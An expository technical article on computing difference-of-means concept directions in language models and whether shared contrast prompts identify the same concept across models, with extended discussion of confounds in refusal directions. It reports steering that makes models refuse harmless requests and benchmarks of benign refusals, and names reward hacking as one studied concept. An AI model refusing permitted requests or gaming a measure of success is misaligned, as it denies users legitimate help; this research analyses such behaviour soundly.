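# Using difference-of-means directions from shared contrast prompts to identify the same concept in different language models

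## Concept directions, contrast prompts and the problem of comparing two models

A difference-of-means direction is a vector that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity to locate a concept, such as truth, sentiment or the refusal of a request. They start with two sets of texts, called contrast prompts, which should differ in that concept and little else. They run both sets through the model, average its internal vectors over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Because the same texts will run through any language model, researchers can repeat the procedure on a second one and report "the refusal direction" of both. However, using the same prompts does not guarantee that the two directions represent the same concept.

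### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer makes two additions to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP) then works on each token separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of layer $l$ on token $i$ as

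$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The running sum is the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. The stream's value at one layer for one token is an activation. A 20-token prompt therefore produces 640 activations in a 32-layer model, so getting a single vector per prompt requires choosing a layer and a token position.

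Chat models complicate the comparison because the software around them wraps each request in a chat template. The template puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. These markers are also tokens, so the model computes activations for them. The markers after the request are the last tokens the model processes before it replies, which is why Arditi and colleagues took their measurements there. Templates and the rules for splitting text into tokens differ between model families, so models from different families receive slightly different inputs from the same prompt.

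### Concepts as directions, and the formula

The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes many properties of a text as directions in its activation space. Such a direction is usually a mixture of all the coordinates rather than a single one. The dot product of an activation with the direction measures how strongly the activation expresses the concept, giving one number per text. The hypothesis has proved accurate enough to be useful, but it may be incomplete even for a simple concept such as sentiment, which *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) splits into one shared direction and a remainder that varies with usage.

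Film reviews make a convenient example. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote a template in which a reviewer states an opinion of a movie, and filled it either with words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or with words such as "horrible" and "hated". Let $P$ be the positive reviews, $N$ the negative ones, and $a(x)$ the activation for review $x$ at the chosen layer and token. The difference of means is

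$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x).$$

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. If the positive reviews average (5, 6) and the negative ones (2, 2), then $d$ = (3, 4). Dividing $d$ by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). Along that direction, the positive average scores 7.8 and the negative average 2.8. A new review with activation (4, 5) scores 6.4, which is on the positive side of the midpoint, 5.3. But $d$ includes every average difference between the two groups, not just sentiment. If the positive reviews also happened to be longer, any effect of length on the activations would be included in $d$ too.

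### Where the practice came from

Researchers were reading concepts off model activations before 2023, but three works set the pattern that most later studies follow. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that represents truth. They ran short, uncontroversial statements, for example about which country a city lies in, through LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and subtracted the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. They preferred this method to a trained classifier mainly because the resulting directions had a stronger causal effect on the model's outputs. To measure this effect, they added each method's direction to the model's activations on false statements and scored the result on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.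 In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions computed from the city statements and tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they could not use such simple statements to distinguish truth from properties such as "commonly believed", and that they had studied only one model family.

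Tigges and colleagues did the corresponding work on sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using the difference of means as one of five methods for finding a direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the difference-of-means direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from logistic regression and 0.83 with the one from clustering. They took this as a sign that all the methods approximate one underlying direction. They may well be right, but all five methods used the same pool of adjectives, so their agreement does not show whether a different set of reviews would have given the same direction.

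Arditi and colleagues identified the refusal direction using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept one per model, chosen by its effect on a small validation set. When they added that vector to a model's activations, the model declined harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses this method, with 450 prompts of each kind and layers chosen at fixed fractions of the model's depth.

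All three groups applied the same method to several models and found that it worked in each. This is evidence that the method is general, but it does not settle whether the resulting vectors represent the same concept in each model. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the forum post that previewed their paper, the refusal team explained that they used the name "refusal direction" for convenience and that the vectors might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret.

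### Why the two vectors have no cosine

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Computing it involves multiplying each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and one in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584, so the cosine between a direction from one model and a direction from the other is undefined.

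Mistral-7B and Llama both have 4,096 numbers per activation, so a program can compute a cosine between their refusal directions, but the result means almost nothing because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on compressing models, restates a theorem that shows why. Suppose we choose a rotation $Q$, change every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it writes $Qx$ instead of $x$, and change every matrix that reads from the stream so that it first undoes the rotation. Each layer then receives the same input as before, since the normalisation step between layers (RMSNorm) only rescales a vector by its length, which rotation does not change. The altered model gives the same output for every input, although every activation in it has changed. Some models use an older normalisation, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and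 so singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a model can be rewritten in an equivalent RMSNorm form, which can then be rotated in the same way.

In the two-number example, a quarter turn changes the sentiment direction from (3, 4) to (4, −3). The cosine between these is 0, although the two models behave identically. If $Q$ flips the sign of every coordinate, the cosine is −1. With 4,096 dimensions and a random rotation, the cosine will almost always be within a few hundredths of zero. We would therefore expect a cosine near zero between Llama and Mistral even if Mistral were a copy of Llama with randomly rotated coordinates.

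Trained models do not use this freedom completely. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some individual coordinates do have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributed this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. But a coordinate that is special in one model has no reason to have the same position in another, so the two models still can't be compared coordinate by coordinate. Vector lengths are also unreliable for comparing models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the average variance per coordinate among texts with the same label, and got about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

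### What "the same concept" can mean

Shared prompts seem to avoid these problems because they identify the concept by texts and labels, not by coordinates, so the two models can have different widths. Computing a direction takes a few hundred runs of the model and one subtraction, with no training. Shared prompts also determine in advance which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other. A method without labels, such as clustering, returns directions that someone must then name and match, and their sign is arbitrary, whereas the difference of means always points from the negative set to the positive one.

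What shared prompts establish depends on what one means by "the same concept", and people use the phrase for at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is same separation: in each model, the direction computed there gives higher scores to the positive prompts than to the negative ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. This claim is weak because it is so easy to satisfy. If 256 prompts are split in half at random, some direction in a 4,096-dimensional space will almost certainly separate the halves perfectly, because there are more dimensions than prompts. Testing the direction on new prompts solves that problem but not the more serious problem of confounds. If the harmful requests also differ from the harmless ones in topic or sentence form, a direction for that difference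 will separate new prompts from the same sources just as well, and it will do so in every model.

A stronger claim is that the direction has the same relations to other directions in each model. Refusal, for example, might lie close to toxicity and far from arithmetic in both. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tested such a claim. They ran the same contrast prompts for ten behaviours through five model families and described each direction by its cosines with the activations of 300 fixed reference texts, which gives 300 numbers whatever the model's width. The directions from four families agreed closely, but Gemma's did not match them. Comparisons like this assume that models differ by little more than a rotation, because rotation preserves angles but uneven stretching does not. They also don't rule out confounds, since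 a direction for sentence form would presumably have similar neighbours in every model too.

The third claim, same work, is that the direction has the same effect on what each model goes on to produce. Researchers test it by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs. Good separation does not guarantee the same effect on output. Sadeghi and Becker found, for truthfulness and sentiment in each of three models, that the direction that best detects the concept is not the one that best changes the output. A single steering test is not enough either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction computed in the same model. Adding either one made the model refuse harmless instructions, but on a second task, designed to distinguish them, they had opposite effects on the model's behaviour. If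 one vector had come from Llama and the other from Qwen, a researcher using only the first test would have counted them as a match.

### Why anyone expects agreement

The difference-of-means procedure does not guarantee that two separately trained models represent truth or refusal in the same way. The best-known case for expecting them to is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because few representations can serve many tasks at once and larger models are more likely to find them. They avoid the coordinate problem by comparing the similarities among inputs within each model. For each input, they list its nearest neighbours in each model and count the overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks were more alike, and better language models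 aligned more closely with vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with the width of the models even when the representations are unrelated, and also rise when researchers report the best match over many pairs of layers. After they corrected for both effects, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near each other remained. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864 on a standard similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the raw similarity must come from something other than learning. The architecture and the inputs are obvious candidates. The inputs could contribute because both models receive the same data,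 and a representation depends on the data as well as the trained model, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

The most recent evidence is more favourable. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the vectors that most increase a model's tendency to produce each word, which comes closer to testing whether vectors have the same effect in different models. Late layers of language models from different families had a similarity score of 0.78, corrected for the width effect, against 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. A single rotation fitted on one set of words also transferred steering vectors for other words between models, with 92% of the effect achieved using an unrestricted linear map.

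Another objection would remain even with better measurement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, an old puzzle from philosophy, to these comparisons. If an internal state occurs both with harmful requests and with something that usually accompanies them, statistical association alone cannot determine which of the two it represents, even if two models agree perfectly.

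The hypothesis probably also applies better to some concepts than to others. Sentiment and factual truth appear throughout every model's training text, so a common pressure towards similar representations of them is plausible. Developers add refusal later, in fine-tuning, each using their own rules and examples. If two chat models share a direction labelled "refusal", it may represent harm, which their common training text describes at length, rather than declining to answer.

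## Computing the mean difference and finding out what it contains

### The computation, step by step

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed mean differences for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in six models. It is a good example because the procedure controlled the texts closely. One pair contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success without doing the task. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 short stories for each concept, in five languages and ten genres. The writing model first wrote a set-up and then two stories from it, one for each concept.

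The researchers ran each story through the model, recorded every token's activation at the chosen layer, dropped the first 50 tokens and averaged the rest to get one vector per story. They then averaged the 1,000 story vectors on each side of the contrast and subtracted one average from the other. Averaging within each story first gives long and short stories equal weight. Researchers who use a single token's activation, as Arditi and colleagues did, skip the first average but otherwise follow the same steps.

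When the texts come in matched pairs $(p_i, q_i)$, the difference of the means is also the mean of the pair differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(p_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(q_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(p_i) - a(q_i)\big).$$

Pairing leaves the formula unchanged, but it helps because anything that affects both activations in a pair equally cancels out in the subtraction. Scherbakov and colleagues tested a version of this by putting each story into five formats, from bare text to a chat exchange in which the request named both concepts. The added text was the same on both sides of a pair, and in Qwen3-8B the directions from different formats had average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

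The last step is to divide the vector by its length, because lengths are not comparable between models. The original vector is also worth keeping, since estimates of sampling noise use its length.

### What the subtraction leaves in

To see how much of the result is the concept and how much is a confound, write the activation for text $x$ as a sum:

$$a(x) = m + c(x)\,u + b(x)\,v + e(x).$$

Here $m$ is common to all the texts, $c(x)$ is how strongly the text expresses the concept, and $u$ is the model's vector for that concept. The term $b(x)\,v$ does the same for a confound, such as length, and $e(x)$ is everything else. Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

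$$d = (\bar{c}_P - \bar{c}_N)\,u + (\bar{b}_P - \bar{b}_N)\,v + (\bar{e}_P - \bar{e}_N).$$

Subtracting the means removes the common part and leaves the concept gap times the concept vector, plus the confound gap times the confound vector, plus an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The confound term disappears only if the confound's average is the same in both sets. The confound can still vary within each set. For example, both sets can contain long and short reviews, provided the mixture is the same.

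Suppose the concept vector $u$ and the confound vector $v$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the concept gap is 0.2 and the confound gap is 1.0. The mean difference is then $0.2u + 1.0v$, which has length 1.02 and a cosine of 0.20 with the concept vector and 0.98 with the confound vector. Calling it "the refusal direction" would be misleading, because it mostly reflects the confound. If better-balanced prompts cut the confound gap to 0.05 and leave the concept gap at 0.2, the cosines become 0.97 with the concept vector and 0.24 with the confound vector.

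If we run the original prompts through a second model, the gaps remain 0.2 and 1.0 because they are properties of the texts. Only the vectors $u$ and $v$ change. Suppose the two models represent length in corresponding ways but refusal in unrelated ways, and that we could map vectors perfectly from one model's space to the other's. The two mean-difference directions would have a cosine of $1.0^2/(0.2^2 + 1.0^2) = 0.96$, which would wrongly suggest that the models represent refusal in nearly the same way. If the length gap were 0.05 instead of 1.0, the cosine would be 0.06, and the mismatch would be obvious.

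We should therefore expect two models to agree on shared prompts even when the confound dominates, as long as both represent the confound similarly. Length and topic are likely confounds of this kind, because every language model has to represent them. Collecting more prompts from the same sources does not help either, since it shrinks the error term but leaves both gaps unchanged.

### A planted topic

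The decomposition assumes that activations add up in this simple way, so it needs an experimental check. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by deliberately introducing a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted its instructions into five topic groups. They built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mixture of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They then steered a model with vectors computed from each set. Another language model rated the output for the concept, relevance and fluency, and they combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

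The researchers report this test's scores for grand-mean centring, a close relative of the difference of means. It subtracts the average over all the concepts' averages from the average activation for one concept, whereas the plain method subtracts the average of a single negative set. Skewing the topics cut its score from 0.565 to 0.306. The cosine between its vector and the planted topic direction reached 0.849, which makes the topic part about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. When the researchers used the topic labels to remove that part, the score recovered to 0.583. The skewed vector therefore still contained the concept, along with a larger topic component that damaged the output.

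The results for the plain difference of means come from a separate comparison without a planted topic. Filtering out variation shared with other concepts raised the plain method's AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points across three models, and raised the score of grand-mean centring by 0.17 to 0.19. The plain vectors therefore seem to have contained more unwanted material before filtering. For the concept of date-related programming in Qwen3-8B, the words closest to the plain mean difference were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". After centring and filtering, the closest words were terms from date-handling code. The plain vector did reasonably well in the only other example, surprise, where the closest word was "wow".

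The filter finds directions along which activations are large for the target concept and small for the other concepts in the dataset, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along them. On the skewed data, it scored 0.543 with a topic cosine of 0.071, without using topic labels. That is a good result for confounds that vary across the whole dataset. But the filter would keep a property found only in the target's texts, because it could not distinguish that property from the concept.

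### Sampling noise

Balanced prompts still leave chance differences between two finite sets, such as a few more stories about ships on one side. Let $d$ now stand for the true difference, the one we would get from unlimited prompts of the same kind, and let $S$ be its squared length. An estimate from $n$ prompts per side is $d + e$, where $e$ is a chance error with average squared length $N$. Two estimates from separate prompts have the dot product

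$$(d + e_1)\cdot(d + e_2) = S + d\cdot e_1 + d\cdot e_2 + e_1\cdot e_2.$$

The last three terms average to zero, and in a space of thousands of dimensions they are usually small. Each estimate has a squared length of about $S + N$, so the cosine between the two is roughly

$$\frac{S}{S+N}.$$

Since $N$ is proportional to $1/n$, we can predict agreement at other sample sizes from one measurement. Scherbakov and colleagues report figures we can use to check this. At 8 stories per side, independent vectors agreed at a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model, which implies an $N/S$ of 1.56 to 1.13. Dividing that ratio by the factor by which the sample size grew gives the predictions in the last column.

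| Stories per side | Measured cosine | Predicted from the 8-story figures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | (starting point) |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (halves of 1,000) | 0.994–0.995 | 0.976–0.982 |

The formula fits the middle row but overestimates the noise in the last row, which is an error on the cautious side. Only about a quarter of the predicted noise remained there, possibly because the halves were balanced over languages and genres, so that differences between languages and genres no longer added any error.

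The cosine between an estimate and the true difference is the square root of the cosine between two estimates. So if two estimates have a cosine of 0.43, each has a cosine of about 0.66 with the true difference. Arditi and colleagues used 128 instructions per set, which would be plenty if the noise were the same as for the stories. But their harmful and harmless instructions were not matched pairs, and they read activations at only one token per instruction, so the noise could well be larger. To check, one can split the prompts in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two directions.

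None of this distinguishes the concept from a confound, because $S$ is the squared length of the true difference, including the part due to the confound. With 1,000 prompts per side, a researcher can estimate the mixture $0.2u + 1.0v$ almost perfectly.

### Agreement among individual pairs

Setting $n = 1$ in the formula gives the agreement between the differences from two single pairs. For the stories, this is between 0.07 and 0.10, so the differences from individual pairs are almost perpendicular to each other even though their average is very stable. This agreement varies a lot between concepts.

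Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed mean differences on Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering works well for some of these behaviours and poorly for others, and it can have the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions. Braun measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference, and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher cosines. It was also more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were well separated along the mean-difference line. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

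Low agreement among pairs has two possible causes. The pairs may share one direction but be very noisy, in which case a larger sample solves the problem. They may also point in several distinct directions, in which case the mean is a mixture of them and more pairs won't help. High agreement is ambiguous too, because a confound present in every pair can make the pairs agree just as the concept would.

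Braun also compared seven types of prompt for extracting the same behaviour. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well, and their success was correlated across behaviours. We would see this if each type of prompt added its own confound to a shared concept component, although other explanations are possible. Whatever the explanation, the direction extracted for a behaviour depends on the type of prompt, even within a single model.

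### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Split-half agreement can be far lower than in the story data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured it for sentiment in three languages, using three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama. In each language, local authors wrote 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, on 25 topics. The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement, repeatedly dividing the fifteen into groups of seven and eight. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half so that shared topics could not make the two directions agree.

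At the final token, agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, from 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and from 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. The languages ranked in this order in all 77 comparisons with complete results. Words break into more tokens in Hausa than in English, and into even more in Yoruba, but three languages are too few to show that this causes the difference. The models have presumably also seen much less Yoruba. By the noise formula, raising an agreement of 0.10 to 0.90 would take about eighty times as many pairs, and the new pairs would have to cover new topics.

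A direction could also be stable without representing sentiment. When Said and colleagues averaged over tokens in AfroLlama's second layer, the Yoruba direction had a split-half agreement of 0.94, but the absolute value of its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997. Length, the dominant confound in the worked example, can therefore dominate in real data too. The direction would have passed a reliability check, but they caught the problem because they had also set a limit of 0.15 on the overlap with length before accepting a layer.

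Reliability also limits how closely two models' estimated directions can agree. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, converts a split-half agreement $r$ into the expected agreement for the full sample. It equals $S/(S+N)$ after $N$ is halved. If two models each have a split-half agreement of 0.5, the full-sample value is 0.67 for each. We should then expect a cosine of only about 0.67 between their estimates, even if their true directions matched perfectly.

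However, this calculation assumes that the two errors are independent, and shared prompts break that assumption. If the positive set happens to contain more messages about food, both models' directions pick up some "food". Said and colleagues found a similar problem when they translated Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the resulting directions with those from the original messages. All fifteen comparisons gave a higher cosine than the calculation predicts, which they attributed to the texts coming from the same sentences. Chance imbalances can inflate agreement between models in the same way, so it is safer to use a different half of the prompts for each model.

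### How an unstable direction can classify well

In Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the three Gemma models, the Yoruba directions computed from two halves of the data agreed at only 0.10. Yet a logistic regression classifier at the same layer labelled 62.5% of new messages correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the story data, vectors computed from 8 stories per side agreed at less than 0.5 but had a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories.

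These results are compatible because an estimated direction can classify well even if a second estimate would differ substantially from it. Suppose the two classes are 3 standard deviations apart along the true difference, and activations vary equally in every direction within a class. The AUROC along the true difference is then 0.98. Along an estimate with a cosine of 0.65 to the true difference, the classes are still 1.95 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.92. Two such estimates would have a cosine of only about $0.65^2 = 0.42$ with each other. Most of each vector is error, but the error is in directions unrelated to the labels, so it makes the classes harder to separate without reversing their order.

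Said and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another reason, which is that different samples of topics may contain different cues to sentiment, each sufficient for accurate classification. High accuracy in two models is therefore weak evidence that either direction is well determined, let alone that the two directions correspond.

### Discriminants and logistic probes

The mean difference depends only on the two class averages, not on how the activations spread around them. The standard way to include the spread is the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, the matrix that describes how coordinates vary together among activations with the same label. In Section 1's sentiment example, the mean difference was (3, 4). Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, with variance 1 in the first and 16 in the second.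 The discriminant is then (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25). It gives little weight to the second coordinate, where the classes are further apart but much noisier. Its cosine with the mean difference is 0.66, and it separates the classes by 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the mean difference.

A discriminant can give weight to a coordinate in which the classes do not differ if that coordinate shares noise with a useful one, because subtracting it cancels some of the noise. Such weights help prediction, but they do not describe how the activation changes when the label changes. The mean difference describes this change, including every property that changes with the label.

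With thousands of dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker handled this by adding a constant to its diagonal, which produces a continuous family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ the within-class covariance and $I$ the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ drowns out the covariance and returns the mean difference. Smaller values bring in more of the adjustment. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, and tested the family on truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model.

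Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering in the main runs was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. Directions at the discriminant end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, although both came from the same texts and labels. A researcher who computes a discriminant in one model and a mean difference in another could therefore find that the directions disagree only because the methods differ.

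Gemma was the extreme case. Its mean difference scored 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, barely above chance, while the best directions in the family scored 0.97 and 0.98. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that most of the length of Gemma's sentiment vector lies along directions that do not carry the concept. This could come from sampling error in a few very noisy directions or from some other difference between the positive and negative reviews. It may also help explain why Kim and Han found that Gemma's directions did not match those of four other families, since a mean difference made mostly of something else could fail to match even if the concept were shared.

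Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, approaches the discriminant's direction when there is plenty of data and both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance. When there are more dimensions than examples, many sets of weights separate the training data perfectly. A lightly penalised probe then converges to the one with the widest margin, which depends on the few examples nearest the boundary, so the probe is probably sensitive to the sample. Said and colleagues compared the two methods on the same halves of their data, and the mean difference was more reproducible than the probe's weights in all 23 cases, clearly so in 17. They tried only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might narrow the gap.

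A discriminant or a probe can reduce the effect of a confound when the confound varies much more within each class than the concept does. In the earlier example, the concept gap is 0.2 and the confound gap is 1.0. Suppose the within-class variance is 0.01 along the concept and 0.5 along the confound. The discriminant weights are then 20 and 2, and the cosine with the concept rises from 0.20 for the mean difference to 0.995 for the discriminant. But if nearly every harmful request is a command and nearly every harmless one is a question, the confound hardly varies within a class. With a variance of 0.01 along both, the weights are 20 and 100, and the cosine is back at 0.20. A discriminant or a probe will keep a confound that follows the labels this closely because it predicts them so well, and separating it from the concept requires different prompts.

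## Choosing contrast prompts for refusal

### What the usual sets leave free

Many studies of refusal reuse the prompts that Arditi and colleagues assembled, or similar ones. According to their forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the harmful instructions come from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC 2023, three collections for testing models' safeguards. The harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions for training assistants. The prompts in both sets are short, single requests in English, and for each model, they all use the same chat template.

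The harmful and harmless prompts can also differ in other ways. The harmful requests are largely about crime, weapons and hacking, while Alpaca covers book lists, education and much else. Words like "ransomware" and "phishing" will appear mostly in the harmful prompts. Because the two sets come from separate collections, their lengths and their proportions of commands and questions may also differ. Any such difference affects the difference of means in every model that runs the prompts. Length and sentence form are easy to balance, but topic is harder, since a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful largely because of its topic. The best option is usually to keep the subject and change the purpose, for example by pairing that request with a question about how bomb-disposal teams are trained.

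The sets also do not determine whether the model refuses. The labels "harmful" and "harmless" describe the request, and most chat models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

### Three contrasts under one name

Researchers use the name "refusal direction" for the results of three different contrasts. A harm contrast compares harmful requests with harmless ones, using labels that people gave the prompts. A behaviour contrast compares requests that a particular model refused with requests that it answered. A phrase contrast compares the wording of refusals, such as "I can't", with the wording of compliance, such as "Of course", and may involve no request at all. If a model refused every harmful request and nothing else, the harm and behaviour contrasts would use the same labels, and no analysis of those prompts could separate harm from refusal. (Harmfulness and refusal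 may also be strongest at different tokens, which a later section covers.)

The mistakes that models make are therefore useful. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sorted prompts into four groups: harmful and refused (HR), harmful and answered (HA), benign and refused (BR), and benign and answered (BA). Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector $h$ to the activation, that being about to refuse adds a vector $r$, and that nothing else differs between the groups. Then

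$$\bar a_{HR}-\bar a_{BA}=h+r,\qquad \bar a_{HR}-\bar a_{HA}=r,\qquad \bar a_{BR}-\bar a_{BA}=r.$$

The last two differences should point the same way, whether the requests are harmful or benign. Joad and colleagues computed all three differences at the same layer and token, then compared them.

| Contrasts compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| HR − HA with BR − BA | 0.28 |
| HR − BA with HR − HA | 0.47 |
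| HR − BA with BR − BA | 0.10 |

If the simple sum were right, the cosine in the first row would be close to 1. Sampling noise would lower it only to about 0.8, since repeated estimates of HR − HA agreed with each other at 0.86 and those of BR − BA at 0.77. The measured cosine is lower than that, so the simple sum is wrong. Either the model represents the two kinds of refusal differently, or the groups differ in something else.

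The second possibility is serious because a model's refusals are not random. The benign requests it refuses tend to contain alarming words, like a question in the XSTest benchmark about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. The harmful requests it answers may be milder or less direct than the ones it refuses. Behaviour labels therefore introduce their own confounds. The benign-refusal direction also changed with the source of the prompts. When Joad and colleagues recomputed it from 23 benign refusals in XSTest, it had a cosine of only 0.15 with the version from their main pool. We should therefore conclude little from the 0.10 in the last row, except that the usual direction from harmful and harmless prompts is a poor guide to what happens when a model refuses a benign one.

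### Sentence form

A researcher tested the effect of sentence form in a 2026 forum post, using nine models from five families. The models ranged from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B, and included base models, which have had no training as assistants. The researcher derived the direction from 15 pairs of contrasting phrases, such as "I apologize, but" and "No problem". They averaged the activations over each phrase's tokens at the middle layer, subtracted one average from the other in each pair, and took the first principal component of the 15 differences, the line along which the differences vary most.

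The researcher then used this direction to rank the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful instructions, and compared each model's ranking with the consensus of the other eight. The mean AUROC was 0.963. Even the base models, which rarely refuse, ranked the requests almost identically to the chat models. This suggests that the direction measures something that all language models represent, whether or not they refuse. The chat models' results alone would have looked like strong evidence for a universal refusal direction.

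To find out what the direction measured, the researcher wrote 20 sets of four matched texts that varied sentence form and content independently. One set contains a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, a statement that bombs can be made from household chemicals, and a similar statement about candles. The researcher then scored all 80 texts along the direction.

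An analysis of variance divides the variation in such scores into parts. One part comes from the difference between commands and statements, one from the difference between harmful and neutral content, and one from the interaction, meaning any effect of harm that is larger in commands than in statements. The remainder is the variation among texts of the same type. Partial eta squared compares each part's sum of squares ($SS$) with the remainder:

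$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}}+SS_{\text{remainder}}}.$$

| Source of variation | Mean partial eta squared | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Command or statement | 0.638 | 9 of 9 |
| Harmful or neutral | 0.083 | 5 of 9 |
| Interaction | 0.002 | 0 of 9 |

These $\eta_p^2$ values can be converted to distances between group means. For two groups of equal size, the distance is about $2\sqrt{\eta_p^2/(1-\eta_p^2)}$ residual standard deviations. Commands and statements were therefore roughly 2.7 standard deviations apart, and harmful and neutral texts were roughly 0.6 apart. The neutral version scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of the quadruplets.

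The near absence of an interaction may be the most informative result. A chat model has reason to refuse a command to explain bomb-making, but a statement about bombs contains no request to refuse. A refusal direction should therefore give high scores to harmful commands and low scores to the other three types, which would produce a large interaction.

However, the forum study has only one author, and it computed a different direction from that of Arditi and colleagues. They used whole instructions and single tokens, whereas the forum study used short phrases and averages over tokens, so it does not test their direction. It does show that a plausible method for finding a "refusal direction" can produce directions that mostly measure sentence form and still agree across nine models. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the higher scores for neutral texts mean little unless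 some other rule fixed the sign.

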